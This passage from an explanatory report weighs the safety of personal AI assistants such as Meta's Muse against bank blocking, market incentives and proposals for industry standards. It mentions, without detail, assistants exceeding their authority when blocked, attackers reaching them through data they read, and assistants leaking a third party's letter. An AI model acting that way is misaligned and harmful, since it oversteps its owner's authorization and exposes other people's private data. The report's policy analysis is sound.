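Blocking assistants protects a bank without requiring it to trust Meta's or OpenAI's tests. But it stops careful assistants as well as careless ones, and it can leave a job half done. For example, an assistant might sign a new broadband contract and then find that the old company won't let it cancel the existing one. Blocking also creates the kind of obstacle that can lead models to exceed their authority. The provider should therefore include blocked websites in its authorization tests and pass the assistant only if it stops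 and tells the owner.

### Whether current assistants are ready

Meta holds that layered safeguards make Muse safe enough to sell and that the market will keep it safe. Sheasha accepts that Muse will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads, but expects its safety systems to make the mistakes rarer and less damaging. Mark Zuckerberg cites such protections when he rejects industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have good reasons to build safe products: keeping customers' trust and avoiding legal trouble.

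Competition does give companies some reason to be careful. Meta delayed Muse to make it more secure, and it would presumably lose users after a widely reported theft. But customers can only punish failures they notice, and a leaked letter may go unnoticed for years. The sister whose letter leaks isn't a customer, and the terms of service reduce the legal risk. OpenAI also sees a weakness in relying on competition. It supports industry-led standards for the most advanced AI, partly because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

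Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, calls the release of agents with such wide access to people's devices "technologically reckless". Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the Reuters tests support part of her complaint. She proposes off-limits markings that operating systems would enforce, which would still allow companies to sell assistants. She mainly objects to companies that interpret a user's permission broadly and leave other people to discover what it covered.

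Others would keep assistants away from sensitive work for now. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News (*Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*) that he would love the help but doesn't trust Muse, dots or any other commercial agent with his email, bank details or health records. He thinks the companies rushed. In a draft paper on security policy, ekr (2026) writes that nobody knows how to secure such systems completely, and that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage.

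That is almost exactly the principle Meta says it followed, so the disagreement is more about whether the limits already work well enough than about how to design an assistant. Using the tiers in the example table, a cautious provider would offer the read-only and reversible tiers widely, and the approval tier only where it had tested the limits and the owners. The case for narrow tasks is that the owner's instructions make the authorization clear and software can check a short plan in advance. But the owner has to think of each task herself, and she may never think to ask about the heat pump.

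A narrow request also protects her only if the assistant's permissions are equally narrow. An assistant that can read her whole inbox and send mail could still leak her sister's letter while drafting a reply to the broadband company.
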